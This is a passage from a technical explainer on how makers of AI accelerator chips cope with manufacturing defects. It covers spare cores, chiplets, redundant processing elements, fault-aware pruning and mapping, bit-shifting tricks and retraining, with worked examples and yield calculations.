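The company may also want a margin for bad wafers. It acknowledges that a cluster of defects could outnumber the spares in one area and disable the whole chip, which would waste the entire wafer. Systematic defects, or cores that are too slow or use too much power, would add to the count without appearing in an estimate of random defects. To give every customer the same number of cores, a maker also has to choose a number that nearly all its wafers can reach. The figure of 900,000 applies to what Cerebras calls its "current shipping product", so it may be partly a commercial choice.

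Spare cores can't compensate for defects in unprotected parts of the wafer. If 1% of a wafer-scale chip's area had no protection, that area would have an average of 0.46 defects, and 37% of wafers would fail. On an H100-sized die, an unprotected 1% would ruin fewer than one chip in 100.

### Working around gaps in the grid

A maker can leave bad cores unused and have the software work around them, instead of replacing them with spares. In *Ouroboros*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a wafer-sized chip for language models that works this way. It has 13,923 cores of 2.97 mm² each and stores the whole model in memory on the wafer. They assumed 0.09 defects per cm², which would make about 37 cores bad, or 0.27% of the total.

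The software assigns each piece of the model to a working core, keeping the total distance data must travel as short as possible. Finding this assignment takes several hours, and since every wafer has its own fault map, the maker or the customer would presumably have to repeat the search for each one.

A core that fails while the chip is in service needs a faster solution. Some cores hold the model's weights, and others hold temporary data about the text the model is processing. If a core with weights fails, the chip finds the nearest core with temporary data. Each core along the path between them passes its weights to the next, and the last one discards its temporary data to make room. This takes less than a millisecond, but the model then has to recompute the discarded data.

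Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that their approach gives a higher peak speed than holding cores in reserve, because it uses every good core. But speed varies slightly from wafer to wafer. Their simulations included the bad cores, but they did not compare the result with a perfect wafer or try other fault rates, so it is unknown how much the faults reduce performance.

Wang, Wei and colleagues simulated language-model training on a wafer with dozens of dies and varied the fault rate. Their software divides the work according to how many working cores each die has left and routes data around broken links. With 25% of the cores failed, the wafer kept nearly 80% of its peak throughput. It probably lost less than a quarter of its throughput because training also spends time moving data, and a failed core does not slow that down.

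Broken links did more damage, and throughput fell sharply when 35% of them had failed. During training, dies often pass data around in a ring, and each step takes as long as its slowest transfer. If each die in the ring is next to the one it sends to, every transfer takes one hop. But if eight dies are arranged in a line, data from the last die must take seven hops to return to the first. A broken link can force a similar detour, and the diverted data compete with other traffic for the remaining links.

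Long wires across the gaps would not solve this. On a wafer, a link longer than about 50 mm has up to 100 million times as many bit errors, according to Wang, Wei and colleagues, and correcting them makes the link 14 times slower to respond. Kung and Lam rejected long wires for a similar reason in 1983.

*WATOS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, tests another training system on a simulated wafer of 56 dies. The system gives less work to weakened dies, sends less data over unreliable links, and stops using dies that have failed completely. With 20% of the links broken, throughput was 18% higher than without these measures, and with 20% of the dies faulty it was 35% higher. These gains are relative to a damaged wafer running ordinary software, so they don't show how much the damage slowed training.

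The 25% in the first of these two studies is about 90 times the share of bad cores that Liu, Zhao and colleagues expect from manufacturing. For a newly made wafer, it matters more that software can handle an irregular grid, because the maker could then activate some of the cores it now holds in reserve.

### Splitting the design into chiplets

A maker can also avoid the problem of large dies by joining several small ones, called chiplets, in one package. A defect then ruins one chiplet instead of the whole chip.

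If the maker splits the 814 mm² die into four chiplets of 203.5 mm² each, 82% of the chiplets have no defects in the mature process, compared with 44% of the large dies. In the immature process, the figures are 36% and 1.7%.

These gains depend on testing each chiplet before assembly. Engineers call a chiplet that has passed its tests a known good die. If the maker joined four untested chiplets, all four would be good with probability 0.82⁴, or 44%, the same as for the large die. The maker can also disable bad cores on each chiplet, as on any other die, and so discard very few chiplets.

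Splitting the chip slows communication. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared a single wafer with 64 separate dies joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. The single wafer had 15% higher throughput on average and used 2% less energy. Both differences should be smaller for chiplets in the same package, because their links are shorter than those between separate GPUs.

Wafer-sized systems can use chiplets too. Both training studies assume a wafer assembled from separately tested dies, because this improves yield and lets designers combine different kinds of die. Cerebras makes the whole wafer in one piece, as do Liu, Zhao and colleagues, so they cannot replace a bad die and have to work around it.

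*ZettaLith* (Silverbrook, 2025) proposes a wafer that contains only wires, with 172 tested stacks of logic chips mounted on top. Every wire has a duplicate on another layer, so a break does harm only if a second one occurs at almost the same place. If a mounting position still fails, the system would lose less than 1% of its performance. Nobody has built or simulated the design, and Silverbrook has filed 38 related patent applications.

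Assembly can also cause defects. If each of 48 dies had a 99% chance of surviving attachment to the wafer, only 62% of the assembled wafers would have no dead dies. If the software could work around up to two dead dies, 99% of the wafers would be usable, and each would lose at most about 4% of its dies.

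## Adding spare processing elements

To sell an imperfect chip that runs the customer's network unchanged and at full speed, a manufacturer has to add hardware that takes over the work of the faulty processing elements (PEs).

### Duplication and triplication

The oldest method, modular redundancy, builds several copies of a circuit and compares their results. Two copies can reveal an error but not which copy is wrong. With three, a voting circuit can take the majority result, so one faulty copy doesn't change the output. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (2026) notes that protecting processing elements usually takes a lot of area and power.

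Most of this hardware is wasted on a permanent fault that the factory has already located, because no vote is needed to identify the faulty PE. Triplicating a 256 × 256 array adds 131,072 PEs, yet the array on the imaginary 814 mm² die has an average of one faulty PE in the immature process and 0.2 in the mature one.

Triplication can reduce the number of good chips. If the array takes up a quarter of the die, tripling it makes the die 50% larger, and a wafer holds about 48 dies instead of 72. In the mature process, 82% of the original arrays have no faults, so a maker that discards the rest keeps 59 chips per wafer, compared with 48 under triplication, counting only faults in the array. In the immature process, triplication gives 48 good chips instead of 26, but a few shared spares could save nearly all 72.

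*Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes two forms of triplication with lower overhead. One triplicates only the adder cells behind the high-order output bits, and the other triplicates only a network's most vulnerable layers.

### Copies on demand

Transient faults are a better reason to replicate, because nobody can predict where the next one will occur. Some recent designs let software turn the copying on and off. *FORTALESA* (Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin, 2025) describes an array whose PEs can work separately or in groups of two or three. In a group of three, all the PEs do the same calculation and one of them also takes the vote. A 48 × 48 array then computes 768 results at a time instead of 2,304. In a group of two, the main PE either averages two conflicting sums or sets the bits that differ to zero. Averaging only halves the error, so a stuck bit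 worth a billion still leaves an error of half a billion.

This design mainly targets transient faults, but it also handles permanent ones and needs no fault map. It is an inefficient remedy for a maker that has a fault map, because running in threes cuts speed by two-thirds, while giving up one of 48 columns cuts it by 2%. Cherezova and colleagues report that their array needs one-sixth of the resources of fixed triplication. They measure resources as area multiplied by power, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase.

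*RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) runs the same calculation on pairs of neighbouring rows in a small accelerator with 48 arithmetic units. If the two results differ, the accelerator stops and the host repeats the calculation. In the fully protected version, none of a million simulated transient faults caused a wrong result. But if a fault is permanent, repeating the calculation would usually produce the same mismatch.

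Other designs make similar assumptions. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on an accelerator for satellites, describes an earlier chip, Aphelios, in which a second, smaller array recomputes only the most significant outputs. *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators* (Cora, Vacca and colleagues, 2026) uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reprogram. Reloading part of the FPGA's configuration corrects a flipped bit but cannot repair a broken wire.

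### Sharing spares along rows, columns and the diagonal

To tolerate permanent faults, a maker can put one spare PE at the end of each row. A 32 × 32 array then needs 32 spares, or 3% more PEs. Putting one spare at the bottom of each column instead requires the same number.

The spares are useful only if data can reach them. One method shifts the work along the row. If the third PE is faulty, the fourth does its work, the fifth does the fourth's, and so on until the spare does the work of the last regular PE. Every PE needs switches that let it skip a faulty neighbour. The other method connects the spare directly to the faulty PE's place in the grid, which avoids the shifting but requires longer connections.

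In a diagonal scheme, each spare serves one row and one column, so spare 3 or spare 7 can replace a faulty PE in row 3, column 7. *Built-in self-reconfiguring systems for fault tolerant mesh-connected processor arrays* (Takanami, 2001) places spares on the diagonal or along two edges of the array, and uses a small neural network to decide which spare replaces which PE.

More wiring gives the chip more ways to reach a spare. Horita and Takanami (1996) note in *A Built-In Self-Reconstruction Approach for Partitioned Mesh-Arrays Using Neural Algorithm* that designers proposed extra tracks of switches between the rows and columns to raise yield, but that these complicate the routing hardware. According to *Hardware reconfiguration for fault-tolerant processor arrays*, the wiring area must grow in proportion to the size of the array to guarantee successful reconfiguration. A simpler version in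 the same work, which shifts faults up or down their columns towards rows with available spares, succeeded up to 99% of the time even with as many faults as spares.

In *Reliability and Modelability Advantages of Distributed Switching for Reconfigurable 2D Processor Arrays*, Parhami (2020) analyses a 5 × 5 array with a spare row and a spare column, for a total of 36 PEs and 60 switches. The array can work around any two faulty PEs, but not every pattern of three. If each PE has a 1% chance of being faulty, at most two are faulty 99.4% of the time, whereas a 5 × 5 array without spares would have no faulty PEs only 78% of the time. These figures count only faulty PEs, although switches can be faulty too.

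That holds only if all 60 switches work. If a switch is a hundredth as likely to fail as a PE, the figure drops to 98.9%, and if it is a tenth as likely, to 93.7%. Parhami considers the higher failure ratios more realistic for arrays of very simple PEs, although a tenth is probably too high. The proposed solution is to build the switches into the PEs, so that a bad switch disables only its own PE.

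### Why 32 spares can fail against ten faults

Suppose a 32 × 32 array has one spare per row and a PE fault rate of 1%. A row is repairable if it has no faulty PEs or exactly one:

0.99³² + 32 × 0.01 × 0.99³¹ = 0.725 + 0.234 = 0.959

The array works only if all 32 rows are repairable, which has a probability of 0.959³², or about 26%. About three chips in four fail because at least one row has two or more faults, even though the array has 32 spares and an average of only ten faults. If the spares can also be faulty, the probability of a working array falls to 24%.

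This is the birthday problem, in which a small group of people is surprisingly likely to include two with the same birthday. More rows make a clash less likely. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Systolic-Array Redundancy Architecture for Offline/Online Repair*, simulated arrays of several sizes and compared an earlier scheme with their own, which divides the array into parts and lets one spare serve several rows and columns. For a 256 × 256 array, the share of cases that each could repair was:

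| Faulty PEs | Earlier scheme | Partitioned spares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.8% | 99.96% |
| 20 | 46.8% | 99.2% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 75.2% |
| 100 | 0% | 2.6% |

The figures for the earlier scheme match the birthday calculation for one spare per row almost exactly.

Diagonal sharing should also do much better than row sharing, because each fault can use either of two spares. Repair fails only when a group of faults outnumbers the spares that can replace them. With random faults at a rate of 1%, this happens in fewer than 3% of 32 × 32 arrays. However, Liu and colleagues found that row, column and diagonal sharing all rarely repaired every fault at a rate of about 1%, so their diagonal version probably had less freedom in assigning spares to faults.

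Clustering makes two faults more likely to share a row. If the ten faults come as five pairs of adjacent PEs, each equally likely to be horizontal or vertical, the array is repairable about 1% of the time, compared with 22% for ten separate faults. A single horizontal pair makes the array unrepairable, because each row has only one spare. All five pairs are vertical only one time in 32, and even then two pairs may have faults in the same row.

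Clustering of faults within an array reduces the share of arrays that can be repaired, but clustering from chip to chip increases it, just as it increases the yield of whole dies. If the average fault rate stays at 1% but the number of faults varies between chips with a clustering parameter of 2, about 42% of arrays are repairable instead of 26%.

### HyCA: recomputing the faulty PEs' work

Liu and colleagues designed HyCA so that the position of a fault wouldn't matter. Its spares are in a separate unit beside a 32 × 32 array, rather than tied to a row or column. The unit has 32 multipliers and a tree of adders, and it redoes the work of any faulty PE. Each PE in the array keeps the running sum for one output.

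1. When the chip is switched on, a self-test finds the faulty PEs. A table with room for 32 entries stores their rows and columns.
2. The array runs as usual, and the faulty PEs produce wrong results. Two small register files save copies of the inputs and weights on their way into the array.
3. After 32 cycles, the register files hold 32 inputs and 32 weights for every PE. The recomputing unit takes those of one faulty PE, multiplies all 32 pairs at once and adds up the products. It does in one cycle what the PE does in 32, so in the next 32 cycles it can serve 32 faulty PEs.
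4. Meanwhile, the other half of each register file collects new data, so the array never has to wait.
5. When the sums are complete, the array writes all its outputs to the output buffer, including the wrong ones. The recomputing unit then overwrites the wrong ones, one per cycle.

With a 3 × 3 filter and 64 input channels, for example, each output takes 576 cycles. The array uses the output buffer for 32 of those cycles, and correcting three faulty PEs uses it for three more.

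The recomputing unit can have defects of its own, so it has one spare multiplier for every four and one spare adder for every three.

Liu and colleagues tested the design at PE fault rates from 0 to 6%, generating 10,000 fault configurations for each rate and trying both random and clustered faults. HyCA repaired nearly every array with up to 32 faults, or 3.13% of the PEs, whether or not they were clustered. The repair rate dropped slightly just below this limit, because some of the unit's own multipliers could be faulty, and fell to zero above it. Row, column and diagonal sharing, with 32 spares each, repaired fewer arrays, especially when faults were clustered.

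Above the limit, the chip drops the columns it cannot repair. At a fault rate of 6%, or about 61 faulty PEs, HyCA kept about 25 times as much computing power as row sharing and ran networks up to nine times as fast. These ratios are large partly because row sharing keeps almost no computing power at that rate.

Liu and colleagues also compared the area of complete accelerators, including 768 KB of buffers but not the rest of the die. HyCA added much less area than the other three schemes. Its spare arithmetic circuits are bigger than theirs, but the switches in the other schemes take more area than everything HyCA adds.

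### Faults that spread to neighbours

HyCA's limit of 32 is based on the assumption that a faulty PE corrupts only its own output, but PEs in this kind of array also pass data to their neighbours. Cherezova and colleagues traced the effects of a bit flip in different parts of such a PE. A flip in the multiplier or the running sum affects one output. A flip in the weight register corrupts outputs down the rest of the column, and a flip in the input register corrupts outputs along the rest of the row.

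In the PE that Liu and colleagues simulated, 16 of the 64 register bits hold an input or a weight. A stuck bit in a register that passes its data on could spoil up to 31 other outputs, and recomputing one output would leave the others wrong. The table would then need an entry for each affected PE, and two such faults could fill it. The switches in row and column schemes are expensive, but they can steer data around the faulty PE and prevent this damage.

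### Scanning for new faults

The recomputing unit can also reserve one group of multipliers to look for faults that develop after the chip leaves the factory. For each PE, the chip saves the running sum at two moments a few cycles apart. The reserved multipliers redo the calculations in between, and the chip checks that the first sum plus the recomputed part equals the second sum. If the two don't match, the chip adds the PE to its table of faulty PEs.

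The scan checks one PE per cycle and takes R × C + C cycles for an array with R rows and C columns, or 1,056 cycles for a 32 × 32 array. On arrays up to 64 × 64, it finished within the running time of every layer of the four networks tested. At 128 × 128, the scan takes 16,512 cycles, and only 5 of ResNet's 21 layers ran long enough for it to finish.

The scan relies on the assumption that a permanent fault corrupts most calculations. It will miss a fault if the data mask it during those few cycles, so the chip has to repeat the scan from time to time.

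### FSA: fewer wires on a larger array

*FSA* (Zhao, Wang and Louri, 2022) applied the same idea to permanent faults in a 256 × 256 array. Its recomputing units read inputs and weights straight from the buffers that feed the array, using the faulty PE's row and column to find the right ones. The faulty PE's sum is set to zero, and a recomputing unit later replaces it with the correct value.

Each unit is a single MAC unit, so it needs 256 cycles to redo a sum of 256 products. The array takes 1,023 cycles to multiply two 256 × 256 matrices and deliver the results. In that time a unit can cover about three faulty PEs, and 256 units can cover about 768, or 1.2% of the array. For longer sums, the array spends a smaller share of its time filling and draining, so the limit approaches one faulty PE per unit, as in HyCA.

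Zhao and colleagues tested much higher fault rates, from 5% to 30%, and report that FSA reduced accuracy loss by 46% on average. The reduction depends on their time limit, which stopped every calculation as soon as the main array had finished. Without the limit, row and column spares also restored the accuracy, but took longer.

The reported speeds are hard to reconcile with the timing formula. At a fault rate of 5%, 256 units would need about 13 rounds of 256 cycles, more than three times as long as the array itself takes. Yet the charted execution times never exceed 1.6 times that of a fault-free array, even at a fault rate of 30%. Layers that fill only part of the array may explain some of the difference, because idle faulty PEs need no recomputing.

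Both groups tested only arrays that keep the running sums in place. Most commercial chips keep the weights in place instead, so a correction must be added to a sum as it moves down a column. Zhao and colleagues describe how FSA could do this, but they estimate that finding the right weights would take 32,896 cycles on average on a 256 × 256 array. The chip might avoid much of this delay by saving the weights for faulty PEs as it loads them.

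### How much area the spares cost

None of these groups gives the added area as a share of a whole die:

| Design | Added area | Measured against | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row or column of spares, as built by Zhao and colleagues | 12.5% | Not stated, probably the array | Permanent faults |
| FSA with 256 units | 3.1% | Not stated, probably the array | Permanent faults |
| HyCA | Less than row, column or diagonal spares | Accelerator with buffers | Permanent faults |
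| FORTALESA | 12–26% | Array | Transient faults, also permanent ones |
| RedMulE-FT, data path only | 2.3% | Small accelerator | Transient faults |
| RedMulE-FT, with control logic | 25.2% | Small accelerator | Transient faults |

A row or column of spares adds 12.5% to the array's area, of which the PEs account for only 0.9 percentage points and the links and switches for the other 11.6. If the array fills a quarter of the die, this overhead is about 3% of the die, and FSA's 3.1% overhead is less than 1%. Wiese and colleagues expect their 25.2% overhead to shrink in larger accelerators, where control logic takes up a smaller share of the area.

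At realistic fault rates, the area of the switches may matter more than the arrangement of the spares. For the 256 × 256 array on the imaginary die, the share of arrays that the maker could use at full speed would be as follows, if the added hardware itself had no defects:

| Spares | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| One spare row that can replace any whole row | 98% | 73% |
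| One spare PE per row | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Eight recomputing units for the whole array | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

But defects can also hit the links and switches. If these add 11.6% to the array's area and every defect in them is fatal, such defects ruin about 2% of arrays in the mature process and 11% in the immature one. In the mature process, one spare PE per row would then save no more chips than a single spare row, the kind of redundancy Google built into Ironwood. A few recomputing units avoid most of this loss because they add few switches and the chip can bypass a faulty unit.

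## Fitting an existing network around the faults

A chip without spares can still run at full speed if the network tolerates losing the results of the chip's faulty PEs. Several remedies rely on this and leave the remaining weights unchanged after training. Others keep using the faulty PE but adjust the numbers so that the stuck bit already has the correct value.

### Leaving out the weights on a faulty PE

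Fault-aware pruning, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, sets to zero every weight that a faulty PE would handle. The weight linking input i to output j always goes to the PE in row i mod N and column j mod N, so if the PE in row r and column c is faulty, pruning zeroes every weight for which i mod N = r and j mod N = c.

Suppose the lower-left PE of a 2 × 2 array is faulty and the network has a layer with four inputs and four outputs. The PE handles the four weights in bold:

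| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 8 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Input 2 | **1** | 4 | **7** | −2 |
| Input 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Input 4 | **2** | −3 | **5** | 2 |

For the inputs (2, 1, 3, 2), the correct outputs are 33, 18, 25 and 22. Without the bold weights, they are 28, 18, 8 and 22. Output 3 is far off, but output 1 is still the largest, so a classifier would pick the right class.

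On a real array the damage is proportionally much smaller. In a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, one PE of a 256 × 256 array handles at most 64 of the 4 million weights. Eight outputs each lose eight of their 2,000 terms, and the rest are unaffected. If the terms are independent and similar in size, dropping m of n terms changes a sum by roughly √(m/n) of its typical size, which is about 6% here.

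In *Robust Computing for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Hanif, Khalid and colleagues compare this with dropout, a common training method that leaves out random neurons so the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.

### Why the chip needs a bypass

Zhang and colleagues point out that loading a zero into the faulty PE is not the same as removing its weight. As with the software bypass described earlier, a stuck bit can still change the zero, and a faulty adder still corrupts the sums that pass through it.

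Zhang and colleagues therefore give every PE a bypass path. A switch chooses between the adder's output and the sum that arrived from above. In a faulty PE, the switch always selects the incoming sum, so the multiplier, adder and weight register cannot affect the output. The bypass adds no clock cycles and works for any network without changes to the weight file.

It adds about 9% to the area. If that means 9% of the array's area, and the array fills a quarter of the die, the die grows by about 2%.

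A bypassed PE still uses some of its registers. One has to hold the sum until it moves to the next PE one clock cycle later, and the inputs still have to pass through to the right. In the array that Hanif and colleagues describe, each PE works with an 8-bit input, an 8-bit weight and a 24-bit sum. Bypassing the PE makes only the weight's 8 of those 40 bits irrelevant. If a stuck bit is in the sum or input register, the maker may still have to give up the column or the row.

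### How many PEs a network can lose

Hanif and colleagues report that the accuracy of the speech recogniser from the 2018 experiments drops to almost zero when 16 or more faulty PEs go uncorrected. With fault-aware pruning, Zhang and colleagues could bypass a quarter of the array, or 16,384 PEs, with negligible loss of accuracy in both the speech recogniser and their digit recogniser. With half of the PEs bypassed, both networks became less accurate, and only retraining brought them close to their original accuracy.

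*Optimized fault-tolerant data processing module for high-reliability CNN accelerator* gives the reason: a wrong term harms accuracy more than a missing one.

The image classifier AlexNet did worse, and its accuracy dropped markedly as the fault rate rose. Zhang and colleagues put this down partly to the way they assigned convolutional layers to the array, which lets a single fault remove a whole input channel from a filter. The dimensions of AlexNet's layers show where this hurts most:

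| Layer | PEs in use | Weights lost from an affected filter or neuron | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 288 | 121 of 363 | 33% |
| Second convolution | 24,576 | 25 of 2,400 | 1.0% |
| Third convolution | 65,536 | 9 of 2,304 | 0.4% |
| First fully connected layer | 65,536 | 36 of 9,216 | 0.4% |

The first layer has only three input channels, for red, green and blue, so it uses three rows of the array. A faulty PE in those rows removes one colour from a filter's input. With a quarter of the PEs faulty, only 42% of the filters would keep all three colours, and every later layer depends on the filters' output.

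Zhang and colleagues say that more sophisticated scheduling might give better results. For example, the software could spread each filter's 363 weights over all 256 rows, so that a fault removes only one or two of them. If the chip has only a few faults, a simpler solution is to move the first layer to three fault-free rows.

This weakness matters much less at realistic fault rates, where most arrays have at most one faulty PE. In about one in 230 chips with a single random fault, the fault hits one of the 288 PEs that the first layer uses.

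Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *eFAT*, studied how much retraining a network needs after fault-aware pruning. At low fault rates, VGG11, an image classifier, could be used without retraining if the customer accepted slightly lower accuracy.

These are mostly averages, however, and reveal little about the worst chips. The networks were also small by current standards, and none was a language model.

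### Choosing which weights to lose

Fault-aware pruning removes whichever weights fall on the faulty PE. Fault-aware mapping first rearranges the network so that the weights removed are the least important ones. Hanif and Shafique published the best-known version of this mapping, SalvageDNN, in 2020.

In the 4 × 4 example, the faulty PE is in the left column, which computes outputs 1 and 3. If the software swaps outputs 3 and 4, the left column computes outputs 1 and 4. The chip then loses the weights 1, 2, −2 and 2, and keeps the 7 and the 5. For the same inputs, the four outputs are 28, 18, 25 and 20. Their errors add up to 7, compared with 22 without the swap.

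The outputs now leave the array in a different order, so the software also has to swap the matching rows of the next layer's weight matrix. It does this once, before the network runs, so the network runs no slower.

In the procedure Hanif describes in *Robust and Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Systems*, the software first estimates each weight's saliency, meaning how much removing the weight would harm the network. The simplest estimate is the weight's absolute value. For each layer, the software then looks for the order of filters that minimises the total saliency of the weights lost to faulty processing elements.

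There are far too many possible orders to try them all, but the problem has a convenient structure. If sᵢⱼ is the saliency of the weight from input i to output j, the cost of placing output j in column c is

cost(j, c) = Σ sᵢⱼ, summed over the inputs i that meet a faulty PE in column c

This cost doesn't depend on where the other outputs go. Finding the best order is therefore an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, and standard algorithms solve it exactly.

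The software can't move individual weights freely. Hanif and Shafique explain that all the weights of a filter must share a column, because the array adds up their products down the column. The order of the previous layer's outputs also largely determines the order of the rows.

Despite these restrictions, the software has plenty of choice when faults are rare. In the layer with 2,000 outputs, it needs only eight outputs for the column with the faulty PE and can pick the eight that lose the least saliency. When a quarter of the PEs are faulty, an output loses about 500 of its 2,000 weights in any column, and the total saliency of 500 weights varies by only a few per cent from one column to the next. Mapping is therefore most effective on chips with few faults, where pruning alone does little harm. Hanif and Shafique acknowledge that both methods reduce accuracy somewhat, depending on the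 number of faulty PEs.

The main advantage of mapping is its speed. Hanif reports that SalvageDNN takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for VGG11 on ImageNet, while a single pass through the training data takes about 100 minutes on a GPU. For 1,000 chips, that comes to 33 hours of mapping or at least 69 days of retraining on one machine. Dave, Marchisio and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems*, recommend mapping when retraining for every chip is impractical. In their design flow, mapping comes first and retraining follows only if necessary.

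Unlike plain pruning, mapping requires a separate weight file for each chip. Whoever installs the network needs each chip's fault map and has to repeat the mapping whenever the network changes.

Some designs also rearrange the bits within a weight. *RescueSNN* does this for spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange short pulses instead of numbers. Small switches reorder the bits so that the more significant ones avoid faulty cells in the weight register. In an 8-bit weight, for example, a stuck cell can hold the bit worth 1 instead of the bit worth 64. The chip can then still use the weight, with an error of at most 1.

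### Making the stuck bit correct

A stuck bit does no harm if its correct value is always the value it is stuck at. In work presented at an IEEE symposium in October 2025, Ait Alama and colleagues use this to keep faulty PEs in service. Their first method, invertible scaling and shifting, changes the numbers that pass through the faulty part and reverses the change afterwards.

Suppose the highest exponent bit is stuck at 1 in a link that carries inputs, and the inputs all lie between −0.9 and 0.9. The correct value of the bit is then 0, and the fault produces enormous numbers. If the software adds 3 to every input, they lie between 2.1 and 3.9. All floating-point numbers from 2 up to 4 have the same exponent, 10000000 in binary, so the highest bit is now supposed to be 1. The output becomes

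Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + 3) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + 3 Σ wᵢ

The last term is the same for every input, so the software can calculate it once and subtract it from the layer's constant b. The shift also makes every input positive, so a sign bit stuck at 0 causes no errors.

Scaling handles the opposite fault, in which the highest exponent bit is stuck at 0. If some inputs are as large as 6, the software divides all the inputs by 4 to keep them below 2, then multiplies the output by 4.

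The same idea works for running sums. In the 32-bit sums discussed earlier, the second-highest bit is worth 1,074 million, while ResNet-18's sums stay within about 76 million of zero. If that bit is stuck at 1, the chip can start each sum at 1,150 million instead of 0 and subtract the 1,150 million at the end. The bit should then be 1 throughout the sum, so the fault causes no error.

Shifting adds little arithmetic. The layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs needs 2,000 additions on top of its 4 million multiply-accumulate operations, an increase of 0.05%. An extra pass through memory could increase the running time by more than that.

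Rounding can be a bigger problem. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/64 apart, so an input of 0.1 becomes 0.094 after the shift, and an input of 0.005 becomes 0. With 32-bit floating point, the steps are about 65,000 times smaller and the loss is negligible.

The method can't fix every fault. Fraction bits change from one number to the next, so no practical shift holds them constant, but Ait Alama and colleagues found that faults in these bits usually do little damage. A broken wire inside the multiplier is harder to deal with, because its effect depends on both numbers being multiplied and there is no fixed bit to match.

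No single starting value works if the same bit of the running sum is stuck at 0 in one PE and at 1 in another PE of the same column. Also, if an input falls outside the expected range, a fault takes effect again without warning.

The second method, elementary tile operations, handles stuck sign bits in weight registers. Suppose the left column of a 2 × 2 array holds the weights 3 and −2, and the sign bit of the upper register is stuck at "negative". The 3 would become −3. The software can avoid this by swapping the two rows of the tile, which puts the −2 in the upper register, where a negative sign is correct. It also swaps the two inputs, so each weight is still multiplied by its own input and the sums stay the same.

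In a tile with 256 rows, about half the weights in any column have the right sign, so the software will almost always find a suitable row. Three faults in the same row of the array are harder to match, because one row of weights must have the right sign in all three columns, and about one row in eight does. Each tile may need a different row order, and the inputs have to arrive in that order, which could slow memory access.

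*Decomposable Architecture and Fault Mitigation Methodology for Deep Learning Accelerators* also combines rearranged data with a sign correction. With 0.1% of the MAC units faulty, ResNet-18 lost less than 0.5% of its accuracy on ImageNet. On a 256 × 256 array, that rate would mean about 66 faulty PEs, many more than random defects should cause.

### Networks with less to spare

All these remedies rely on spare capacity in the network, and developers often reduce it before deployment. They prune weights that contribute little and quantise the rest, storing them with fewer bits. A compressed network might therefore tolerate fewer faults. The pruned image classifiers that Sadi and Guin tested were somewhat more sensitive to faults, which offers some support for this.

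Quantisation seems to be less of a problem for fault-aware pruning. Hanif and colleagues describe the networks in the pruning experiments as 8-bit, so the speech and digit recognisers were already quantised when they tolerated the loss of a quarter of the processing elements.

Earlier pruning is a more serious concern. Zhang and colleagues started with unpruned networks, and a network that has already lost most of its weights would probably not stay accurate after losing another quarter. But a realistic chip has only a few faulty PEs, and earlier pruning can then help, because the software can assign weights that are already zero to the faulty PEs.

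In the layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, the fault does not affect an output if all eight of its weights on the faulty PE are zero. If 90% of the weights are zero and the zeros are scattered at random, this is true of 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the outputs. That makes about 860 candidates for eight places, so the fault would not reduce accuracy. If half of the weights are zero, about eight outputs qualify, which is just enough.

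This advantage disappears if the chip skips zeros to save time, or if the developers removed whole filters and left a smaller matrix without zeros. If the smaller matrix has fewer inputs than the array has rows, a faulty PE also removes a larger share of each affected output. With 64 inputs, it removes 1/64 instead of 1/256. But such a layer leaves 192 of the array's 256 rows empty, so the software can usually move it to rows without faults.

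Quantisation is an obstacle to scaling and shifting, because that method needs unused range. Inputs that take up all 256 values of an 8-bit format leave no room for a shift. If the bit worth 64 is stuck at 1, only the numbers from 64 to 127 and from −64 to −1 are unaffected, so the software would have to fit the inputs into one of these ranges, which has 64 levels instead of 256. Running sums usually have more room, since designers make them wide enough for the largest possible total.

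## Retraining the network for a faulty chip

Fault-aware retraining adjusts the surviving weights, which fault-aware pruning and mapping leave unchanged. Retraining restores more accuracy but requires the training data and, in its basic form, a separate training run for every faulty chip.

### The retraining loop

Zhang and colleagues start with a trained network and the chip's fault map, and proceed as follows:

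1. List every weight that a faulty PE would handle, and set those weights to zero.
2. Train the network for one epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. This updates all the weights.
3. Set the listed weights to zero again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of epochs.

Suppose an output should equal 3x₁ + 2x₂, and a faulty PE handles the second weight. The training data are three inputs, (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), with correct outputs of 5, 12 and 13. Without the second weight, the outputs are 3, 6 and 9, too low by 2, 6 and 4.

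To update a weight, training multiplies each error by the matching input, adds up the products and multiplies the total by a small number, here 0.05. For the first weight the total is 2 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 26, so the weight rises by 1.3. For the second weight the total is 28, so training raises that weight from 0 to 1.4. The chip cannot use the second weight, so step 3 sets it back to zero.

| | First weight | Outputs | Sum of errors |
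|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chip | 3 | 5, 12, 13 | 0 |
| After pruning | 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 12 |
| After one update | 4.3 | 4.3, 8.6, 12.9 | 4.2 |
| After many updates | 4.86 | 4.9, 9.7, 14.6 | 4.0 |

The first weight can partly replace the second because x₁ and x₂ tend to be large together. A real network has many more weights to adjust, including those in later layers.

With half of the MAC units faulty, Zhang and colleagues' speech recogniser lost only 0.1% of its accuracy after retraining, and AlexNet lost 8%. Retraining AlexNet for 25 epochs took about an hour. With a quarter of the units faulty, its accuracy was only slightly lower after 5 epochs than after 25, so 12 minutes of retraining were enough. Zhang and colleagues did not show that the shorter retraining also works with half of the units faulty.

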